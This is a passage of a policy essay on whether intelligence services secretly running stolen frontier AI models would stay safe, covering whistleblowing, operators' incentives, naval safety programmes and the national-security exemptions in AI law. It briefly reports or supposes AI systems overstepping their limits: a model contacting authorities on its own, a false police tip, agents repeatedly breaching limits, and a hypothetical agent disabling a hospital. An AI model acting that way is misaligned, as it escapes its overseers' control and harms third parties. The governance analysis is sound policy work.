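Someone in a foreign service would need a country willing to take them in, as Pasechnik and Alibek had. Governments can offer a new identity and money, and might do so readily for news of a stolen frontier model. But a defector's family may face punishment at home. The host government might also keep the information to itself, as Britain did at first with Pasechnik's. It would have more reason to tell the model's developer about the theft than to tell anyone about an accident abroad.

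### Fewer people who could talk

A secret programme that gives much of its work to AI agents would need fewer staff, and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers. If each staff member independently had a one in a thousand chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63 per cent with 1,000 staff (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 3 per cent with 30. The true rate may be far lower. David Grimes, a physicist, estimated in 2016 from three exposed conspiracies that it could be as low as about four in a million. At that rate, even a programme with 1,000 staff would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of exposure each year.

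The chance of a leak depends on more than the number of staff, and people do not decide independently whether to talk. A service can vet and watch 30 people more closely than 1,000, and it can more easily work out who talked. People who care about publishing may also refuse to join, as Medvedev did in 1958. But a small team is harder to divide into compartments, so each member probably knows more. Pasechnik could describe his own institute and parts of the wider network, while Alibek, near the top, could describe nearly all of it. One defector from a team of 30 might be able to explain where the model came from, what it had done wrong and who had ignored the warnings.

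The agents themselves might occasionally send a report. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to contact the authorities or the press when its instructions encouraged bold action and its users appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. An operator who held the weights could train the model not to do this, or cut it off from the internet. Outsiders would also have trouble believing such a message after another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026.

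## Does the operator's own stake in avoiding accidents replace outside scrutiny?

Defectors and leaks usually expose an accident too late to prevent it. That would matter less if fear of an accident were enough to make a secret operator careful. A ruler whose security services relied on a stolen model would be among the first to suffer if its agents got out of control, because those agents would already be inside the networks that keep him in power. A spy chief whose agent attacked the wrong target could quickly lose both the model and the job, and the secret could get out.

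Secret use has other advantages. A company that sells AI passes much of the harm from its mistakes on to customers and strangers, while an intelligence service is itself harmed by the bad intelligence its AI produces. The service has no product launch to meet and no investors to reassure, so it can stop for a month if something looks wrong. It might run a few dozen agents on a handful of tasks and have somebody read every log, which no company could do for hundreds of millions of users. It can also afford good testers. On this view, outside scrutiny mostly gives companies a motive for caution that they lack, and a ruler who dreads an accident already has that motive.

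### When a careful operator still declines a safeguard

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared two ways of making people take care. Liability makes them pay for harm after an accident, while regulation requires precautions beforehand. He argues that which works better depends on whether the authorities or the people running the risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

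A secret operator's own stake in avoiding accidents gives it a reason to be careful, as liability would, but without courts it bears only the harm that falls on itself. Two of Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation favour relying on that stake. The operator knows its own use of the model better than any official could, and its self-restraint costs the public nothing to administer. But victims can hardly sue an operator they cannot identify, and a ruler who runs the model cannot lose more than everything he has, even if an accident harms millions of other people.

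Suppose a safeguard, such as a month of extra testing, costs c and cuts the chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁. If an accident would cost the operator L, the safeguard is worth buying when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c.

The same formula applies to everyone together, with the total loss H in place of the operator's own loss L. An operator can therefore go wrong because L is much smaller than H, or because it misjudges p₀ and p₁.

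| | Operator bears little of the harm | Operator misjudges the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | 2 | 2 |
| True fall in accident risk | 5% to 1% | 5% to 1% |
| Fall the operator expects | 5% to 1% | 0.5% to 0.1% |
| Operator's own loss in an accident | 40 | 400 |
| Gain the operator sees | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| True gain | 8, to everyone (who would lose 200) | 16, to the operator alone |

The operator that would lose 40 would gain 0.04 × 40 = 1.6, which is less than the cost of 2, so it declines, even though everyone together would have gained 8. It would accept only if its own loss exceeded 50, a quarter of the total.

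The operator that would lose 400 in an accident has a very strong motive to avoid one. But nobody sends it accident reports, so it thinks the risk is a tenth of what it really is. It too sees a gain of only 1.6 from the safeguard and declines it, although the safeguard was worth 16 to it. It could go on making this mistake for years. If the true risk is 5 per cent a year, it has a 77 per cent chance of going five years without an accident (0.95⁵). If the risk were 0.5 per cent, the chance would be 98 per cent, so the operator can learn very little from five accident-free years about which figure is right.

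These numbers are invented, and others would favour the operator. With a loss above 500, it would buy the safeguard despite its mistaken estimate. A ruler who expected to lose 4,000 could underestimate the benefit nearly eightyfold and still buy it. A very large stake therefore makes up for a good deal of ignorance, but it doesn't help with a danger that nobody in the programme takes seriously. If the operator puts the chance of some failure at zero, the expected gain from the safeguard is zero however large L is. The Soviet officials who believed that the RBMK's control rod fault would never matter were in roughly that position.

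Secrecy also makes some safeguards more expensive. If an outside tester costs 2 but has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the theft, and exposure would cost the operator 300, the tester's expected total cost is 5. An operator that fears exposure more than accidents will spend money to avoid outside scrutiny.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), regulators also get the level of care wrong because they know too little about the risk, and using liability and regulation together generally works best. A regulator who believed the 0.5 per cent figure would have waived the same safeguard. For activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, however, Shavell (1983) concluded in the working paper behind his article that authorities should impose direct constraints.

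### Leaders' fears and their staff's incentives

In Shavell's terms, the operator is one person weighing costs and benefits. In an organisation, the person who fears an accident seldom decides whether to run the next test. Suppose a ruler knows the true risk and would lose 400 in an accident, but leaves the decision to a project manager who would lose only 30, mostly through damage to their career. A safeguard would reduce the manager's expected loss by 1.2, but the deadlines missed because of it would mean a loss of 2, so the manager skips it.

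The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents no matter how much their leaders want to avoid them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before staff can work out what is happening. Extra warning devices can make accidents more likely because each one adds complexity. A large group of AI agents that exchange messages and act within seconds probably fits this description.

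In later work, Perrow gave the argument from self-interest some weight. He thought it helped when powerful people were exposed to a system's dangers, as they are when they fly. But he also valued good information about errors, and the presence of many regulators, unions and suppliers around the operator. A secret programme keeps the first advantage but loses much of the other two.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, constant training, several people checking the same thing, and staff who may act on a problem without waiting for orders. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory. In principle, an intelligence service could do all of these things.

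*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, tested two theories of accidents on American nuclear forces. Few leaders have had a greater stake in avoiding an accident than those in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night that month, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

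Nobody at either base wanted a nuclear accident, and the alarm that nearly launched the fighters was itself a safety measure. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that organisations learn badly from near misses because people who might be blamed have reason to play them down, as local managers at Savannah River may have done when they kept reactor incidents from top officials.

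Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, summarises her idea of the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually came to treat as normal what they had once considered an anomaly. For Challenger, the anomaly was how rubber seals called O-rings behaved in cold weather. For Columbia, the shuttle that broke up in February 2003, it was foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the wing.

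The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how, over 22 years, NASA's managers came to think of foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They saw a foam strike on video of Columbia's launch, decided it was not dangerous long before anyone had analysed it, and did not authorise photographs of the wing in orbit. Vaughan largely wrote one chapter of the report, so the board's agreement with her isn't independent confirmation. These managers had every reason to fear a disaster, but they were overconfident and did not look for damage.

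People who monitor AI agents could also come to see violations as routine, for example after an agent has overstepped its limits 50 times and nothing bad has followed. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been starting to see them that way when they let a test continue in June 2026.

Outside warnings can fail when nobody with power has to act on them. NASA is an awkward example for defenders of outside scrutiny because it works in public. An outside panel had advised it on safety since the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that it had no independent and effective safety organisation, and in 1999 a review team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk. None of these outsiders could stop a launch. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve each flight, but Columbia's final flight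 went ahead without that change.

### American submarines after Thresher

The US Navy's submarines are probably the best evidence that a secretive organisation can make itself safe. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered submarines, sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last refit, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, as many as they could without delaying the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all.

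At least one of the submarine's joints probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the pipes used to blow water out of the ballast tanks. Everyone aboard had their life at stake, but the navy's rules at the time let the submarine sail with most of those joints unchecked.

Within two months the navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme whose only purpose is to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. A submarine could not dive to its full depth until inspectors had certified it. Workers have to sign for each job, and the navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. The navy refuses to certify a submarine if records are missing, however good the work. Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme, can trace some metal back to the quarry it came from.

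Three separate offices take part in each certification. The "technical authority", made up of engineers, sets the standards and decides whether to allow an exception. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and a safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop the process until the others have dealt with its objection.

Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, 454 submariners died in them. Since SUBSAFE began the navy has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented, though the cause is still disputed.

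Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, points out that the count depends on what people include. It leaves out USS Miami, for example, which the navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012. The long average also exaggerates the contrast, because losses had already become rarer. From the end of the Second World War to April 1963 the navy lost three submarines at sea: Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026, and the chance of losing at most one would have been roughly one in 3,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement, though better designs and a smaller fleet probably account for part of it.

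The navy's own stake in avoiding accidents did not prevent its SUBSAFE programme from deteriorating. In 1984 the command ordered a thorough evaluation, and the next year it set up an independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies. Several components that SUBSAFE covered also failed. After the Challenger disaster added urgency, senior reviewers found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to see the standards as goals rather than requirements. The navy had drifted in the same direction as NASA, and it needed auditors with no schedule to keep, and NASA's public accident, to correct the problem.

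SUBSAFE also tries to make the staff ashore feel some of the crew's fear. Each year they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers join sea trials. An AI programme has no obvious equivalent of putting the designers on board, because the harm would mostly fall on strangers.

### The navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the navy's nuclear propulsion programme (Naval Reactors) in 1948, made his own stake in safety a standard for everyone else's work. Asked why he was so obsessed with safety, he said that he wanted everything "so safe that I would be happy to have my son operating it", according to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

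The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) counts more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation by December 2024, without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed anyone's health. If the true rate were one accident in about 2,500 reactor-years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in a record that long. With the 97 reactors now in service, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years. The programme also uses its own definition of a reactor accident, which does not cover the loss of the submarine Thresher, although the reactor's shutdown deprived the crew of the power they needed to drive it upwards.

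Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, described how the programme worked when he was director. The law gives the director an eight-year term. Headquarters had about 380 staff, and its section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme. About 50 people reported directly to Bowman, so bad news could reach him in many ways. When staff disagreed, they presented both sides to him before he decided. They worked out which solutions were technically acceptable before considering cost and schedule.

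Bowman told Congress that Naval Reactors had no separate department imposing safety on everyone else, because he thought each engineer should be responsible for it. The Columbia board instead argued that the programme succeeds because the people who own the technical requirements are independent of the managers who worry about money and deadlines. The two accounts are compatible, since safety was part of the engineers' ordinary work and no project manager could overrule them. Bowman also kept a small section of full-time safety specialists to check that nobody was "normalizing" threats and to keep in touch with the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

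Some of the praise for Naval Reactors comes from people with ties to the programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and five members of the board's analysis and support team were also veterans of the programme.

Naval Reactors also learned from accidents outside the navy. After Three Mile Island in 1979, Rickover said in a Naval Reactors statement that he wanted to see whether he could learn anything useful from the accident. Between 1996 and 2003 the programme taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of Challenger. It could do so because a public inquiry had investigated that accident and published its findings.

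The programme lets outsiders check some of its results. It has published environmental reports every year since the 1960s, and federal and state officials take their own measurements near its bases and shipyards. Yale and New York University studied the health of submariners, and in 2022 Johns Hopkins extended an earlier study to more than 370,000 shipyard workers. According to the Department of Energy, none of these studies found a cancer risk linked to radiation exposure.

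Outsiders have much less influence over the reactors themselves. Bowman listed writing and enforcing the safety standards among his own duties. The present director, Admiral Bill Houston, praised "transparent regulatory oversight" in a statement to a Senate committee in April 2026, but his own office is responsible for much of that regulation. The programme largely regulates itself and has kept an excellent safety record for more than 70 years, which is evidence against the claim that secret work is bound to be unsafe.

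### What a covert AI operator could copy

The navy first responded to the loss of Thresher by restricting how deep every submarine could dive until it understood the accident. This would be the easiest response to copy. The operator of a stolen model could keep its agents off the internet, or away from its most valuable systems, until they had passed a fixed set of tests. This would limit what the agents could do without exposing the operation.

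The operator could also set up an independent technical authority of engineers who decide when the model may run and who answer to someone other than the officers who want its results. The ruler would have to be willing to lose an operation because an engineer refused to let the model run. Independence would also be difficult in a programme of 30 people, where the engineer and the officer probably work in the same corridor and have the same boss. And the authority would need to know everything about the model and its uses, which compartmentalisation is meant to prevent.

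The Columbia board examined a third organisation, which is closer to what a secret programme would need. The Aerospace Corporation, created in 1960 to support the government's national security work, checks the design, hardware and software of American air force rockets before launch and formally notifies the air force by letter whether each rocket is ready. It has its own laboratories and is under no schedule or budget pressure from the launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for the rockets it checked, against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The commercial rockets were different, and some were new, so the checks cannot account for the whole difference. Still, outside engineers can evidently do this work for a military customer. An intelligence service could commission a similar body, though its engineers would have to keep a theft secret as well as a design.

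A secret operator would find the record-keeping harder to imitate. Naval Reactors documents the reason for every technical requirement, and SUBSAFE can trace a part from raw material to finished ship. A thief who took only the weights has no such records for the model. A programme hiding a crime also has reason to write down as little as possible.

The operator could not copy the navy's experience. Naval Reactors has worked for decades on one basic type of reactor, whose physics its engineers understand and which tends to stabilise itself when something changes. Its engineers often look after a system they helped design years before. A stolen frontier model soon goes out of date, and its own developers cannot fully explain its behaviour. The operator's staff did not build it, and they would have to start again with each new theft.

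The operators of a secret AI programme could study other people's accidents, as Rickover did, for as long as others keep publishing them. But they would not face the outside pressure that the US navy does. American nuclear-powered ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, and the Department of Energy says the navy's nuclear programme recognised from the beginning that it would need acceptance abroad as well as at home. A foreign government that lost confidence in the ships could turn them away, and Congress could cut the programme's funding. Part of the admirals' stake in safety therefore came from outsiders who could deny them ports or money. A secret AI programme doesn't need access to foreign ports, and its funders may be the same few people who want it to continue.

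## Which laws reach a security service running a stolen model

Congress and foreign ports can press the US Navy to run its reactors safely because they know it has them. A law can, at least on paper, bind an operator nobody has heard of. Its usefulness against a stolen AI model depends on whether it covers security services and whether anybody able to enforce it finds out that one is running the model.

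The theft itself is a crime under American law, which punishes people who steal trade secrets for a foreign government. In 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies, but they could not arrest the officers, and none has stood trial. If a theft stayed hidden, prosecutors would not even know whom to charge.

AI safety rules often don't cover security services. If a service breaks no rule by running an untested model, a regulator who discovers it has nothing to enforce. A parliament can extend the rules to security services, but regulators would still have to find a service that is running a model in secret.

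### Security exemptions in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that supply AI and organisations that use it. *Article 2 Scope* of the amended 2026 text still excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". Another sentence exempts systems kept outside the EU if people use their output inside it only for those purposes. Neither sentence specifies whose national security it means. Read literally, they exempt a foreign service that uses a stolen model against Europeans.

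The Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*) justifies the national security exemption on the grounds that security work has its own operational needs and that national security is "the sole responsibility of Member States" under the EU treaties. The operational argument has some force, since filing technical documents with a regulator would give spies another place to look. The treaty argument concerns who may make the rules, so it leaves each government free to write strict ones.

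*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a commentary by a legal scholar, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's court. In 2020, for instance, the court held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered telecoms companies to pass bulk data to its security agencies. A similar ruling could narrow the AI Act's exemption. But the 2020 ruling depended on what private companies had to do, so it would be little help against a service using its own servers.

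The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products, also exempts those "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the treaty entirely. A proposed EU decision reproduced by EU Monitor describes national security activities as excluded from the treaty's scope, a looser reading than the text supports.

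China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, exempt organisations for a different reason. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A Chinese intelligence service that kept a stolen model for its own staff would therefore be exempt, as would a car company that used a model only in its own offices. If the intelligence service offered the model to the public as a chatbot, the measures would apply, including their requirement that providers use foundation models from lawful sources.

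### American rules for American agencies

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so the president sets most of the AI rules for its security agencies. These rules cover "national security systems", the government computers used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. President Biden's memorandum NSM-25, issued in October 2024, came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI and set out steps to protect people's rights, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. President Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described the old memorandum as an outdated burden on American adoption of AI, while EPIC, which campaigns for privacy, opposed the change.

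The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It also requires the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and makes agency heads accountable for obeying the law. Officials had 90 days, until early September, to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. No public version seems to have appeared. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may deal with accidents. The published text defines "AI incident response", which includes technical malfunctions, but never uses the term again. The memorandum also rules out any right that an injured person could enforce in court.

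NSPM-11 directs intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. That is ordinary intelligence work, and the memorandum does not order anyone to steal or run a foreign model. If an American agency did run one, it would be under these rules.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of the same systems, followed a week later. It calls for new standards on which incidents agencies must report. Depending on the system, reports go to the director of the NSA, who acts as "National Manager" for all these systems, or to the chief information officer for the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon or the federal government. If each office takes all the time allowed, agencies will have until about 9 December 2026 to update their procedures. Such a standard might cover an AI agent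 that broke out of its limits, but almost certainly not a model that mistranslated intercepted calls, since nobody would have breached the system's security.

NSA (2026) calls October's voluntary practices for AI accidents "particularly crucial" for people who protect national security systems, but the agencies that issued them only "strongly encourage" their adoption.

Most agencies' own AI rules are harder to see, but the Department of Homeland Security has published its directive. It covers the department's intelligence staff and its national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, if the waiver breaks no law or government-wide policy and the officer records the reasons. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy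 & Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, objected that no independent office reviews a waiver, neither Congress nor the public is told of it, and it never expires (FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). An official who wanted to run a stolen model under this directive might need only a waiver from the department's own chief AI officer.

### Laws that bind the developer

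Many laws and proposals could cover a model that an organisation uses only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European examples and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. The obstacle to applying these texts to a thief is usually how they define who must comply.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations or have begun to. A security service that copies the finished weights has not trained a model, so the law does not cover it. Retraining the copy with 1 per cent of that computing power would still leave the service far below the threshold. The legitimate developer has to report certain accidents, and a large one must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees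 in using its models internally. These duties do not apply to a service that uses a stolen copy internally.

California's SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a theft that has hurt nobody so far does not have to report it under that heading. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, required developers to report theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments later brought the Act closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

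A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary regime for the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*.

### Who has to report one theft

Suppose an intelligence service copies the weights of an American company's unreleased model and runs them in a data centre in its own country. Analysts use the copy to sort intercepted messages, and AI agents running on it break into foreign networks. One agent goes beyond its instructions and disables the computers of a hospital in an EU country.

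| Who has the duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in California | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State emergency office |
| Developer that signed the EU's code of practice | Theft of weights | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
| Developer listed on an American stock exchange | A cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after deciding that it does | The public |
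| Hospital in the EU | A serious disruption | 24 hours for a first warning | National cybersecurity authority |
| Maker of software sold in the EU | Attackers exploiting a flaw in it | 24 hours for a first warning | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| The service | Whatever its own government requires | Set by its own government | Its own government |

Only victims have a legal duty to tell anyone outside the service's own government. Most of these duties start only when the victim discovers something, and discovery was slow even at Fireworks AI. A developer that never noticed the copying would not have broken any reporting rule.

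The hospital would report that its systems had failed, and perhaps that somebody had broken in. The rules do not require it to find out whether the intruder was an AI agent, or which model it was. The hospital reports to a national authority and the developer reports to California or the EU, and nobody has a clear duty to compare the two reports. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the hospital could write to the state emergency office if it somehow suspected an American model.

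The US attorney general can delay even the announcement a company must make to investors if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A government that learned of the theft might well want a delay, for example to watch the thief without being noticed.

The table does not include the analysts' use of the model. If a mistake by the model led to a wrongful arrest, none of these rules would require anyone to report an AI accident.

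### If a contractor runs the model

Hiring a company to run the model would change little under the AI laws. Under Recital 24, the EU exemption also covers private entities. The Council of Europe's treaty covers private actors working for a public authority, but its national security clause applies to them too. In the United States, an emergency directive under NSPM-12 can cover a system that a contractor operates for an agency, so the NSA could order such a system shut down, as it could an agency's own.

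Ordinary law reaches a company more easily than a state. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by an American who said the Ethiopian government had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. Foreign states are generally immune from such suits, and the exception he relied on did not cover spying directed from abroad.

NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, claimed similar protection after WhatsApp accused it in 2019 of attacking about 1,400 users. American courts rejected the claim. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million, which the judge cut to about $4 million while barring the company from targeting WhatsApp again. WhatsApp sued after detecting the attacks on its own servers. A developer whose stolen weights ran on a contractor's machines would have to find out some other way, perhaps from an employee protected by whistleblower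 law.

### If civilian agencies share it

Sharing the model with civilian agencies would matter more in the EU because, under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a system built for national security comes within the Act if somebody uses it "temporarily or permanently for other purposes", such as ordinary policing. Whoever uses it for those purposes must then make it comply. A police force that used the model to assess suspects could have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight and keeping logs. Lawmakers postponed those requirements in 2026, and they now start to apply in December 2027.

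The security service's own use would still be exempt. The service could also send the police finished reports instead of sharing the system, and the police might not know that a model had written them.

National security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, as the commentary on Verfassungsblog points out. A domestic intelligence agency and a police unit may investigate the same bomb plot with the same software. The operator would first judge which category its work fell into, and a regulator could challenge that judgement only if it knew about the software.

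### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use. Stealing something is a way of acquiring it, and the duty applies in peacetime. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

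A hacking agent meant to destroy an enemy's power stations is probably a method of warfare, sorting intercepted messages probably isn't, and software that chooses targets is somewhere in between. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If governments accepted this, both a stolen model used for targeting and the missile it directed would need a review.

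The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. The policy has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NSPM-11 required an update by early September 2026.

A careful government could test a stolen model thoroughly in an Article 36 review. But the treaty does not require it to publish the result or even confirm that a review took place, so nobody outside would learn what the reviewers had found or missed.

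### Responsibility for harm abroad

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. No international court has applied this rule to an AI agent, but a government whose officials had set the model running would probably struggle to argue that the model had acted on its own. A state that has broken international law must stop the violation and make full reparation.

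There must first be a breach of international law, which has no general ban on spying, so copying a foreign company's files may break no rule between states. Disabling a hospital looks more serious, but governments disagree about why it would be unlawful. France treats damaging cyber operations as violations of sovereignty. Britain argued in 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, and that the main limits are the bans on force and on coercive interference in another state's affairs. On the British view, the hospital's government might have a weaker claim if the agent attacked by mistake, because an accident is not coercive.

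The International Court of Justice has held a state responsible for a hidden danger without proof of who created it. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible because it watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The judges accepted that a victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state controls the place where the proof would be. Albania did not pay the compensation until the 1990s.

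This precedent would help a government that had identified the service responsible but could not inspect its data centre. It also suggests that a state that knows its model is dangerous may have a duty to warn. But the mines lay in water that Albania guarded, while an agent's traffic can pass through rented servers in several countries. Both states must also accept the court's jurisdiction, which China, Russia and the United States do not generally do.

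### Who can inspect a secret programme in a democracy

A democracy can replace some of the missing outside regulation with officials who have clearance and some independence from the service. US law requires intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including any "significant intelligence failure". An incident in which an AI agent disabled a foreign hospital should qualify, but the agency makes the first judgement about what is significant. It might see a model's history of inventing translations as a technical problem and not report it.

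The CIA's inspector general has more independence than the one who reviewed MKULTRA in 1963. Since 1989 the president has appointed the inspector general, with Senate confirmation. The director can still block an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but has to explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. An inspector general with access to the agency's records could read the logs of a stolen model and question the people who run it.

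Courts see less, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some kinds of surveillance in secret, mostly after hearing only the government's side. In 2011, after a disclosure by the government, one of its judges found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year under a programme the court had approved on a different understanding of what it collected. A service that used a stolen model to analyse the results of approved surveillance would not need a judge's approval for the model itself.

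Britain gives judges a larger role. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and then a judicial commissioner must approve warrants for the most intrusive surveillance and hacking. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors can examine the services' records, and the services must report errors to the commissioner. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine the services' policies and spending but has limited access to current operations.

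Anyone can complain to a British tribunal about the intelligence services without proving that they were a target. In 2015 the tribunal ruled against GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for the first time, because the rules on receiving data from the NSA had been secret until the case forced the government to disclose some of them. The complaint followed Edward Snowden's leaks, so the tribunal's power to investigate had been of little use on this data sharing until he broke the law to reveal it.

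These bodies mostly check whether an operation was lawful and what it cost, and none of them exists to test AI models. Specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute could test a stolen model for dangerous behaviour, but a British service has no public duty to bring one to them. In the United States, under NSPM-11, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and the director of national intelligence are to write standard methods for testing AI in security work. Two White House officials will review the methods before any publication. The agencies that use the models will therefore design much of the testing themselves.

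The British commissioner has a panel of technical advisers, but by law the panel advises on how changing technology affects surveillance powers and how the services can intrude less on privacy. If a stolen model confused two telephone numbers and the service listened to the wrong person, the mistake could reach the commissioner as a surveillance error. But no rule would require anyone to report to the commissioner that the model had invented a troop movement and a minister had acted on it.
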